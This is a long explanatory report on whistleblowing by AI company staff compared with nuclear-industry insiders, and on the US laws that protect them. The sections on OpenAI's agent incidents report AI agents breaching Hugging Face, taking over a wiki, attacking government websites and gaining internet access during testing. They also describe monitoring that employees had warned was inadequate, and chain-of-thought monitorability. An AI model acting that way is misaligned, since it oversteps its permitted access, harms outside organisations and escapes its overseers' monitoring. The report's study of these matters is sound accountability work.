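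Anthropic's promise about contracts lets people who sign its agreements raise safety concerns in public, but it does not guarantee that a current employee who does so will keep their job. Nanda signed the letter by name and kept working at Google DeepMind. That is encouraging, but it is one case, and the letter did not criticize Google in particular.

OpenAI's ban on media leaks shows that it has not accepted the fourth principle, but the survey makes the company look more protective. The institute asked whether companies protect staff who go to outsiders, "e.g., regulators, accredited journalists, civil-society groups", when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the answer for full protection, then added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. The institute still gave it 10 out of 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, which is hard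 to reconcile with that note.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also chose full protection and scored 10. If they meant that literally, they have accepted something close to the fourth principle. But neither had published a full policy by January 2026, and OpenAI's note is a good reason not to rely on a ticked box. An employee considering showing a journalist a confidential test result would need to read the policy's exact wording and, ideally, consult a lawyer. xAI said only that it protected reports to a competent regulator.

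### What can a published policy show?

Anyone can read a published policy to learn who may report, what they may report and to whom, and how soon they should hear back. Outsiders can also point out what is missing. For example, AIWI noticed that OpenAI's policy did not promise the monthly updates that California law requires for some reports. OpenAI may send them anyway, but an employee reading the policy would not know to expect them.

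A policy doesn't show whether managers follow it. Managers may leave a critic out of meetings or give them duller work, and such penalties are hard to prove. Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". People who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to AIWI, so these answers may not be typical.

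AIWI also warns that 95 percent of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first. But most whistleblowers start that way, including about three-quarters of those who received SEC rewards in 2021. Most victims of retaliation would have reported internally even if doing so carried no extra risk. An employer also can't punish someone for a report it never hears about. The figures suggest that reporting internally adds some danger, but much less than 95 percent implies.

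The results that AIWI wants companies to publish at level 2 would be better evidence. The Future of Life Institute gave all eight companies it graded, including these five, zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work. Anthropic has since made some progress by promising its board quarterly updates on reported breaches of its framework and planning a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its main procedures. But it has not promised to publish regular figures on how many people report concerns or what happens to them.

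Even those figures would need careful reading, because a company that receives few reports may have few problems, or its staff may be afraid to use the system. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer government fines and serious lawsuits.

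## What have AI company staff disclosed since, and what happened to them?

William Saunders, a researcher who left OpenAI in February 2024 and later signed the "right to warn" letter, testified about his concerns to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 17, three months after the letter. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified at the same hearing. She lost her seat in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and he then returned.

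The one important new claim Saunders made to the senators was that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had. An inspector with access to OpenAI's records could have checked the claim. It is consistent with the memo about weak security that Leopold Aschenbrenner says he sent to the board.

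Much of the rest of his testimony was either already public or a forecast. He warned that o1, OpenAI's newest model, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but OpenAI had published that finding when it released the model five days earlier. He also thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, might arrive in as little as three years, which would be September 2027.

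Toner told legislators that outsiders often dismiss talk of artificial general intelligence as science fiction or marketing, but that the leading companies are seriously trying to build it and many of their staff think it could, at worst, lead to human extinction. Her testimony could not show that those staff were right, but it was evidence that their fear was sincere. Jacob Coxon made the same point to a much larger audience two years later.

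### Departures from OpenAI and the resignations of February 2026

By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). Some explained why, including Jan Leike, who moved to Anthropic. He wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In October, Miles Brundage, who led a team studying how ready the world was for advanced AI, resigned and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for it.

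OpenAI closed Brundage's team when he left. In February 2026 it also disbanded the Mission Alignment team after 16 months and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist", The Next Web reported. Achiam has since left too, as have head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who used to lead safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

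Outsiders can count departures without a leak, but departures are hard to interpret. Some people leave for better offers, and a company may close a safety team to have its specialists work alongside the people who build the models. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made roughly that argument when Heidecke left. Still, a company that keeps replacing its safety leaders loses people who remember what it promised and why.

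Several warnings came from inside AI companies in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter in which he wrote that the world was "in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He added that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to act on their values, at Anthropic and elsewhere, but he gave no examples.

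Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned as the company began to test advertising in ChatGPT. People tell the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and Hitzig argued in a New York Times essay that advertising based on those conversations had "a potential for manipulating users", as quoted by the radio station KFGO. OpenAI had said that ads would not affect ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the company to keep that promise at first but to come under growing financial pressure to break it.

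Hitzig's essay was a judgement about how the company would behave later. It disclosed no secret, because the advertising plan was already public. An OpenAI engineer posted a vaguer warning on X that week, writing, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing."

The same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired one of its top safety executives in January. She had opposed the company's plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO.

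The two accounts contradict each other on whether she discriminated against anyone, and neither side has published evidence that would settle it. The order of events proves little, because a company might use a complaint as an excuse to remove a critic, but an executive who opposes a product can also mistreat a colleague. Her objection to the erotica plan became public only because a newspaper reported on her dismissal.

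### Jacob Coxon and the warnings of September 2026

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September drew far more attention than the ones in February. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he compared AI's development to the film *Terminator*.

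Besides these forecasts, he made a factual claim, that the people who build AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that a senior colleague had publicly agreed with him.

The colleague was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the research on making models behave as their developers intend. Hubinger put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). This was only his personal estimate, but he still worked at Anthropic, so it could not be attributed to a grudge against a former employer.

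Anthropic's leaders have expressed a similar fear. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, as did Altman and Elon Musk, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026). The company also warned in its filing for a stock market listing that AI might pose "existential risks to humanity". The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a company that believes in the danger should keep building the technology. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders, while Coxon thinks the race itself is the problem.

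On October 5 Coxon took his warning to the New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited AI whistleblowers to testify. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to send representatives only after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not replied. Anthropic chose Logan Graham, whose team tests its models for dangerous abilities.

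Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, were also listed as expected witnesses. Coxon stood by his warning at the hearing, according to a video accompanying CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Unlike a post on X, the hearing allowed council members to question a former employee and a company's representative on the same day.

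David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause supports OpenAI's claim that it is willing to stop, although it stopped only after something had gone wrong. Robinson had a close view of how the company reported on safety, but his complaint is harder to test because "broken" could mean anything from rushed deadlines to managers who ignored bad results.

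Many more people warned without resigning. The Next Web reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had cited a petition by more than 1,100 AI company employees when he told three companies to pause development. A petition called Pacing the Frontier, which may be the same one, had 394 signatures from OpenAI alone. A company can fire one outspoken researcher much more easily than 394 employees, but a text that hundreds of people would sign probably contains little that only a few of them know.

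### How OpenAI's agent incidents became public

The public learned most about OpenAI's agents from outside investigators, journalists and the people the agents had attacked. Hugging Face announced the July breach five days before OpenAI confirmed its role. On July 31 a group of House Homeland Security Democrats (2026) wrote to Altman that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". They noted that one of the models involved had not yet been released.

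OpenAI gave more details over the next few weeks. It presented a technical account at a security conference on August 6 and published a longer one on August 26. It also let two outside groups, Redwood Research and the AI-testing non-profit METR, investigate for six days. METR also published its findings on August 26.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, sent OpenAI a list of questions on August 10. According to his office, OpenAI referred him to the presentation, the blog post and the outside assessments in its reply. In September, Casar sent follow-up letters to both OpenAI and Anthropic, complaining that they were not treating their incidents with "the seriousness required".

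By then outsiders had found another case. In early September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki. OpenAI reportedly knew about the wiki "for months", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Turner and Amber Scorah, said the company had kept quiet for "weeks". On either account, OpenAI knew and did not tell the public until someone else found out.

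More cases followed in September, including attacks on an Australian government health site and US government websites. At the start of October, OpenAI said it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity". The phrase could cover anything from a serious attack to a failed login attempt, so OpenAI's agents may not have broken into all of them. Altman admitted that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents.

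A company may have good reasons to wait before announcing a breach. It needs to find out what happened, and publishing too early can help other attackers exploit the same flaw. But those reasons rarely justify hiding the breach from its victims, and they get weaker once the flaw is fixed. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for when to disclose.

The most serious disclosure by insiders was that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before July, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported this exchange. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October 29 letter to Altman in which Casar and 19 other House Democrats repeated the account. OpenAI's reply to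 Casar at the end of August had not mentioned the warnings.

This warning deserves more weight than most because the employees named the particular safeguard that later seems to have failed. Large companies receive many internal warnings, so it is easy to find one that seems prophetic after an accident. Outsiders read about the weakness only after the accident, as with Parker Jones's memo on the Goldsboro bomb, though they waited months rather than decades.

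OpenAI has since provided some evidence that the two employees had a point. In late October, it said it had replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring system, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. If that result is right, better monitoring might have given staff more than a day to step in. But the replay was an easier test than a real incident, because the engineers already knew what kind of behaviour the monitors had to catch.

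The names of the two employees are not public, and neither is what happened to them afterwards. They may have suffered no penalty. Unlike Coxon, who became famous for a general warning, they gave a precise one to the people who could act on it, and it apparently changed nothing until the agents had attacked another company.

### Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers?

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to use.

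Korbak and Balesni also worked on chain-of-thought monitorability. Many AI models write out their reasoning in words before they act, and people or other programs can read it to catch a model planning something it should not do. Some newer designs make the reasoning harder to read. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree to limit such designs, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI.

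OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

The three researchers kept silent for a week, then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on October 8. They also posted short statements on X about what the company had told each of them. The table gives their side, based on the posts as Forlini and Koch reported them and on the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

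| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Jasmine Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
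| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew about his work, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Korbak said he heard the reason only in a meeting and never in writing. The head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

The researchers also denied a rumour that they had leaked information for The Information's September 1 article on the design of OpenAI's Astra model. They wrote that they did not know who the source was, and that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Another rumour involved a memo written for the board. They said OpenAI had never raised it with them, so they had been unable to respond.

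OpenAI responded within hours, in a statement on X on October 9. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, and that it had never fired anyone, including them, for raising safety concerns. It also praised the researchers' work and their "willingness to speak up". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company gave no more specific reasons for the firings.

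Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, but this is his inference, and the letter contains no direct evidence for it. The letter is strongest on how the company worked at the time. According to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was making up its rules as it went along, so employees were dismissed in October for conduct that had been normal in September.

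OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear and the researchers' claim that the rules were changing could both be partly true. A company may have a written rule against sharing information without approval, and its managers may ignore that rule during an emergency. Balesni wrote of an "understanding" that senior people supported his work, which is weaker than saying they had approved each document he shared. But if directors and executives knew what he was doing and nobody told him to stop, firing him without a warning would be harsh.

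### The Signal messages and the outside safety group

More details about OpenAI's investigation emerged in late October. According to Constantin, the company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, automatically deletes such messages after a set time.

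Many people who work on sensitive subjects routinely set their messages to delete automatically, which also limits the damage if someone steals a phone. An investigator could suspect that people who do this have something to hide, but the setting alone doesn't show what anyone wrote. It may also have destroyed evidence that could have cleared the researchers or proved OpenAI's case.

OpenAI had invited Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, to help investigate the Hugging Face breach, so some contact with its staff was plainly allowed. The question is whether the researchers shared anything beyond what OpenAI had agreed to share. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Nolan cited a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information under investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a competitor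 might find useful and outside safety experts might not need.

OpenAI had fired researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. It was not clear what either had leaked, according to Woo and Palazzolo in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a document about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing the sensitive parts. Balesni gives a very similar account of his own conduct. If both men are telling the truth, OpenAI and some of its safety staff have disagreed for more than two years about whether an employee may decide what is safe to share.

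Neither side's account of the three researchers fits the word "whistleblower" well, though many people, including Casar, called them that. OpenAI accuses them of something closer to leaking, while they say they were doing their jobs. None of them claims to have been fired for reporting wrongdoing to a government agency. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI policy, thought the law probably did not protect disclosures to private safety groups.

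Koch and two co-authors said in their opinion piece that OpenAI's behaviour was contradictory. On September 12, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord under which companies would work with an outside auditor. OpenAI fired the researchers two days after that.

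A company can reasonably invite auditors in through agreed channels and still forbid its staff from passing them information privately, much as a bank lets inspectors see its books without letting each clerk send them files. But this is reasonable only if staff know which channels the company has agreed to. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

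They also asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable and to go ahead with embedding outside auditors, because they feared the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to give METR less access. OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. It also agreed that keeping advanced models monitorable would take a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

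The firings may damage OpenAI's safety work mostly through their effect on people who were never accused of anything. Wang warned that anyone still at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". She has an obvious interest in that view, but her argument does not depend on whether the firings were justified, because if OpenAI had good grounds and kept them secret, a careful employee would still have to guess what to avoid.

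### What is still unknown about the firings

The House Democrats' letter of October 29 contained 11 sets of questions. The lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who raised safety concerns or spoke to safety groups or oversight bodies. They asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information.

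The lawmakers also urged OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI later said that pause had ended four weeks before they wrote. They either had old information or meant another restriction that was still in force, and in both cases they evidently lacked current information about what the company was doing.

The lawmakers gave OpenAI until November 13 to answer. Neither side appears to have published any answer by early December, so outsiders can't tell which documents or messages OpenAI objected to, or which written rule each researcher broke. It's also unclear whether the researchers agreed to let the company search their phones, or whether the reported Signal chats played any part in Wang's dismissal, since she says the reason she was given concerned an email account.

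OpenAI could answer some of these questions without revealing trade secrets by publishing the rule it applied and the date it told staff about it. The researchers can describe their own conduct, but they may be unable to prove they shared nothing confidential, because they would have to show what they shared, and some of those messages may no longer exist.

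## What did the law offer nuclear insiders?

Under American law, a nuclear war planner who tells the public about a danger can go to prison, and can lawfully report it only to people who must also keep it secret. By contrast, the law has protected nuclear power plant engineers since 1978 from being fired for reporting safety violations, and they can ask the Labor Department to enforce that protection.

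### Why a war planner has little defence in court

Section 793 of the Espionage Act, which prosecutors used against Ellsberg, covers information about the national defence. The Act never defines that phrase, but in 1941 the Supreme Court interpreted it broadly to include the armed forces and related preparations for war. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023) explains that the information doesn't need to be marked as classified. However, the government must show that it kept the information closely held and that disclosure could harm the United States or help another country.

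The Act makes it easier to convict insiders who hand over documents, which are the best evidence, than insiders who only describe what they know. If someone describes a war plan from memory, prosecutors must prove that the speaker had reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Prosecutors don't have to prove this about someone who hands over the plan itself.

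A good motive is no defence, because guilt under the Act depends on whether a person wilfully gave the information to someone who wasn't entitled to it. A defendant can argue that the disclosure was harmless, but not that it was worth the harm. Proving harmlessness is difficult because judges usually accept the government's view of what is damaging, though the argument can sometimes help. Prosecutors reduced the charges against Thomas Drake, who gave a newspaper information about the National Security Agency, after it emerged that much of the information was already public. But according to Mulligan and Elsea, no court has ever acquitted anyone because the public interest justified an otherwise illegal disclosure.

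### Weapons data that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act has a stricter rule for facts about the weapons themselves. It makes a category of information called Restricted Data secret from the moment it exists until officials decide to release it, whereas most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) shows that Restricted Data covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy.

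An engineer like Parker Jones, or a physicist who has never worked for the government, could therefore create a secret just by writing down a calculation about a bomb's switches. The rule can also make it a crime to discuss facts that are already public, according to *Born secret*, on Kris Yotam's wiki.

The penalty depends on what the person intended. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* sets a maximum of life in prison for someone who means to injure the United States or help another country, and ten years for someone who only has reason to believe the data will be used to do so. *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, a separate offence, requires neither, and its maximum penalty is a $12,500 fine. An engineer with good intentions might face only the fine under these provisions, but prosecutors could still charge the same disclosure under the Espionage Act.

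These laws reach well beyond civil servants. The main sections of the Espionage Act apply to everyone. The offence that carries the $12,500 fine covers current and former officials, members of the armed forces, and the staff of contractors and licensed nuclear companies. Under another law, government employees, contractors and consultants face up to five years in prison if they knowingly take classified material to an unauthorised place and intend to keep it there. Ellsberg worked for RAND rather than the government for much of his time on war plans. Today, an AI company employee with a security clearance who works on a classified government project is subject to the same criminal law.

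### The lawful routes to Congress

Intelligence staff had no statutory procedure for taking a secret complaint to Congress until 1998. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, sets out the procedure that Congress then created for an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a breach of law in an intelligence activity:

1. The employee or contractor reports the concern to an inspector general.
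2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible and, if so, send it to the head of the agency.
3. The head of the agency has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible or doesn't pass it on accurately, the employee can go to the committees directly. They must first notify the head of the agency and must follow the agency's instructions for protecting secrets.

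The 1998 law set out how people could complain but did not protect them from punishment for doing so. Congress added a general ban on reprisals in 2010. In 2012 President Obama issued more specific protections, including for security clearances, and Congress wrote them into law two years later.

Obama's directive left contractors out, and Congress did not give them specific protection against reprisals until January 2018. Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor at the National Security Agency, leaked classified documents to journalists in 2013 and said that the official channels did not protect people in his position.

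The protections are still weak because agencies largely police themselves. Under Obama's directive, the head of an agency had to consider an inspector general's recommendation to undo a reprisal but did not have to accept it. An employee who loses a clearance can appeal within the government, but the 2014 law gives them no right to sue. *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, a fact sheet from POGO, which campaigns for government accountability, calls legal protections "toothless" without independent enforcement.

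An agency can also hold up the complaint itself. In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting intelligence director did not forward it to Congress within seven days because White House lawyers had said executive privilege might protect much of it. Congress received it on September 25, after the administration had released its record of the call. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent, but this settled only part of the dispute.

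A separate law protects military officers' reports to members of Congress, inspectors general and the chain of command. It would cover letters to Congress like the ones Harold Hering wrote after the Air Force removed him from missile training. It is less clear whether it would cover his original question to an instructor, because he was not accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

Even if today's intelligence channels had covered Ellsberg, he could have used them to report only some of what he knew. If Admiral Felt did pass on his nuclear authority against Eisenhower's wishes, a planner could report that as a possible breach of orders. But predelegation itself was the president's decision, and official strategy was to bomb China whether or not it had joined the war. A planner could argue that such a plan was a substantial and specific danger to public health, but the agency would probably reply that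 this was a policy dispute, which the law excludes regardless of how many people the policy could kill.

### Three engineers leave General Electric

Nuclear power companies also have secrets, but a safety problem at one of them can violate published rules that a regulator enforces. Their engineers can then report a specific violation, although the best-known nuclear engineers to speak out in the 1970s made a much broader complaint.

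In February 1976 Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California. Minor had designed safety and control systems, Hubbard had designed control rooms, and Bridenbaugh had led an industry group that reviewed equipment for containing radiation. They told the press that they would campaign for a state ballot measure to limit new reactors. Minor (1976) wrote in his resignation letter that reactors and nuclear weapons were "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet".

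Minor said a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama the year before had shaken him and convinced him that some safety systems were inadequate. But TIME's *The San Jose Three* found no new arguments in the engineers' press conference. The engineers said they had told their superiors about their doubts, while General Electric insisted they had never raised any broad concern. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a group with strong views about changing the world, and some scientists suspected a political motive.

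Senator John Pastore, the chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, had supported nuclear power for two decades. According to Nader's *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, Pastore nevertheless invited them to testify on February 18, along with an engineer who had just left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses reactors.

Congress passed a law protecting nuclear workers two years later. It would not have helped the three men much, because nobody had fired them and their main complaint was about nuclear power as a whole. However, the current version protects testimony to Congress about nuclear safety law, so it might have let them testify without resigning first.

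### How section 211 works

The protection is now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. It covers staff of the NRC, the Energy Department (which is responsible for the nuclear weapons laboratories), companies that hold or seek NRC licences, and those companies' contractors. It also covers staff of the department's contractors if the government insures those contractors against claims from nuclear accidents, but not staff of contractors in the Navy's reactor programme.

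The original Senate report described protection for people who testified, gave evidence or brought a case. The current text, in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, also protects people who tell their employer about an alleged violation of nuclear law, or refuse to take part in one after explaining why it is illegal. It doesn't list talking to journalists or reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

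That can leave out insiders at weapons laboratories even when their employer is covered. James Doyle, a nuclear policy specialist at Los Alamos, published an article calling for nuclear weapons to be abolished. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2014), senior managers then asked for copies of all his publications because someone at the House Armed Services Committee wanted them, and officials refused to tell him who or why. Doyle later lost his job. Section 211 probably gave him little protection, because an article about policy is not a report of a violation.

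An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates. The employee must show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment, though it need not have been the main reason. The employer can win only with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report. An intelligence agency accused of retaliation only has to show that it more likely than not would have done the same thing.

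The department is supposed to investigate within 30 days and issue an order within 90. If it has not made a final decision after a year, and the employee didn't cause the delay in bad faith, they can take the case to a federal court, which considers it afresh. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar right for AI workers after 180 days.

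An employee who wins gets their job back with lost pay, and can ask for reasonable legal costs, which the employer must then cover. The department can also award compensation for other harm. The NRC's *Employee protection* rules also forbid any employment or settlement agreement that discourages people from giving safety information to the NRC, a safeguard that OpenAI's former staff would have found useful.

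### George Galatis and the fuel pool

George Galatis was a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, which owned the Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut. In 1992 he noticed that workers refuelling the reactor moved all 580 of its fuel assemblies into a pool of cooling water, although the plant had permission to put in only about a third of them. Used fuel stays hot, and the company had never properly analysed what would happen if the main cooling system failed while all the fuel was in the pool. Galatis thought the water could boil.

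A colleague, George Betancourt, agreed with Galatis but told him that if he reported the problem, "you're dogmeat". According to TIME's 1996 cover story *Nuclear Warriors*, supervisors denied the problem for 18 months. The company hired consultants, who sided with Galatis. One calculated that the pool could reach 216 degrees Fahrenheit, just above boiling point. Another, a retired NRC official, questioned Galatis about his motives for four hours, then changed his mind and advised the company to reward him. A company vice-president argued that the calculations were too cautious and that staff would have plenty of time to fix any fault.

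When Galatis finally went to the NRC, he learned that its officials had known about the practice for a decade. They considered it safe if a plant's cooling system could handle the heat, but Millstone's was not designed to. In August 1995 he filed a formal petition, which the NRC rejected in October as outside the scope of the rules he had filed it under. Two weeks later the NRC changed the plant's licence to allow the full move. By then the company was rushing to fix six serious problems with the pool, most of which Galatis had already raised.

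The NRC's inspector general confirmed that the company had been moving fuel improperly for 20 years. He found no conspiracy, but told TIME that "the agency completely failed". Section 211 could have helped Galatis if the company had fired him, but it could not make the NRC act on his warning. The law bars the NRC from delaying action on a serious hazard because of a retaliation dispute, but in Galatis's case the NRC did not see a hazard.

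Retaliation at Millstone could also be hard to prove. The company had a bonus system that rewarded people who didn't raise expensive safety problems, although it said it had other bonuses for those who did. TIME reported that two dozen employees said the company had fired or demoted them for raising concerns, and that the NRC fined the company in two of those cases. Some of the other claims may have been unfounded, but according to an internal document, 38 percent of staff did not trust managers enough to raise concerns willingly.

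In October 1996 the NRC (1996) blamed Millstone's management for the continuing problems and ordered the company to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and have an outside body oversee it. The order could help people who had never filed a complaint, whereas section 211 mostly helps one employee at a time, after they have been punished.

### How well has section 211 worked?

Few people use section 211 today. Over six years OSHA completed 155 cases under it, less than 1 percent of its whistleblower cases. It completed 43 in each of fiscal years 2018 and 2019, but only 10 in 2022 and 16 in 2023. The fall could mean that companies retaliate less, that they settle disputes privately or that employees have lost faith in the process. The number of completed cases doesn't show how many employees deserved to win.

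OSHA can also take much longer than lawmakers intended. Under the similar law for aviation workers, OSHA took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, according to Wilson and colleagues. This delay makes the right to go to court after a year important, but a person who has lost their salary still has to pay a lawyer or find one willing to wait for payment.

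The Energy Department's separate programme for its contractors' employees, including those who work on nuclear weapons, is better documented. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed it in *Department of Energy* (2016) and found that many contractors overstated how freely their staff could raise concerns. Only about 5 percent of employees replied to some of the contractors' surveys. Independent reviews of the same kind of workplace used sounder methods and found problems.

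The GAO also found that employees struggled to use the programme without a lawyer. In one case, officials dismissed a complaint as too vague, then dismissed a more detailed version because they thought the employee had changed the story, FEDweek reported. The department had issued only two violation notices against employers. It often sent complaints back to the contractor they were about, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say*. This could expose employees to the same bosses they had feared when they went to the department.

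The Labor Department may soon move section 211 cases from OSHA to another of its offices. Under a 2026 proposal described by the legal news site JD Supra, OSHA would keep about two-thirds of its whistleblower staff but handle only retaliation claims under the general workplace safety law. Because there are so few nuclear cases each year, the new office could have trouble building up experience unless OSHA's nuclear specialists moved too.

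## What does the law offer AI workers?

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, so their employees depend mainly on section 1102.5 of that state's Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that an employer may not punish an employee for reporting a breach of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. The section protects employees who are mistaken, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe someone had broken the law.

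But AI companies can create many dangers without breaking any law, as the signers of the "right to warn" letter complained. Section 1102.5 would protect an employee who told the government that a new model could help people make biological weapons only if releasing the model was illegal. Bullock and Arnold compare AI to the file-sharing service Napster, which started in 1999. In 2005, courts were still working out which services like it were legal.

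Trade secret law has the same gap. A 2016 federal law lets people give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without risking a lawsuit or prosecution, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect an engineer who gives a regulator confidential test results about a danger that breaks no law.

A fired employee could still argue in court that the firing violated public policy. Judges in many states treat such firings as unlawful even if no statute forbids them. But even lawyers often can't predict whether that argument will succeed, so it is little comfort to someone deciding whether to speak.

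### What California's SB 53 added

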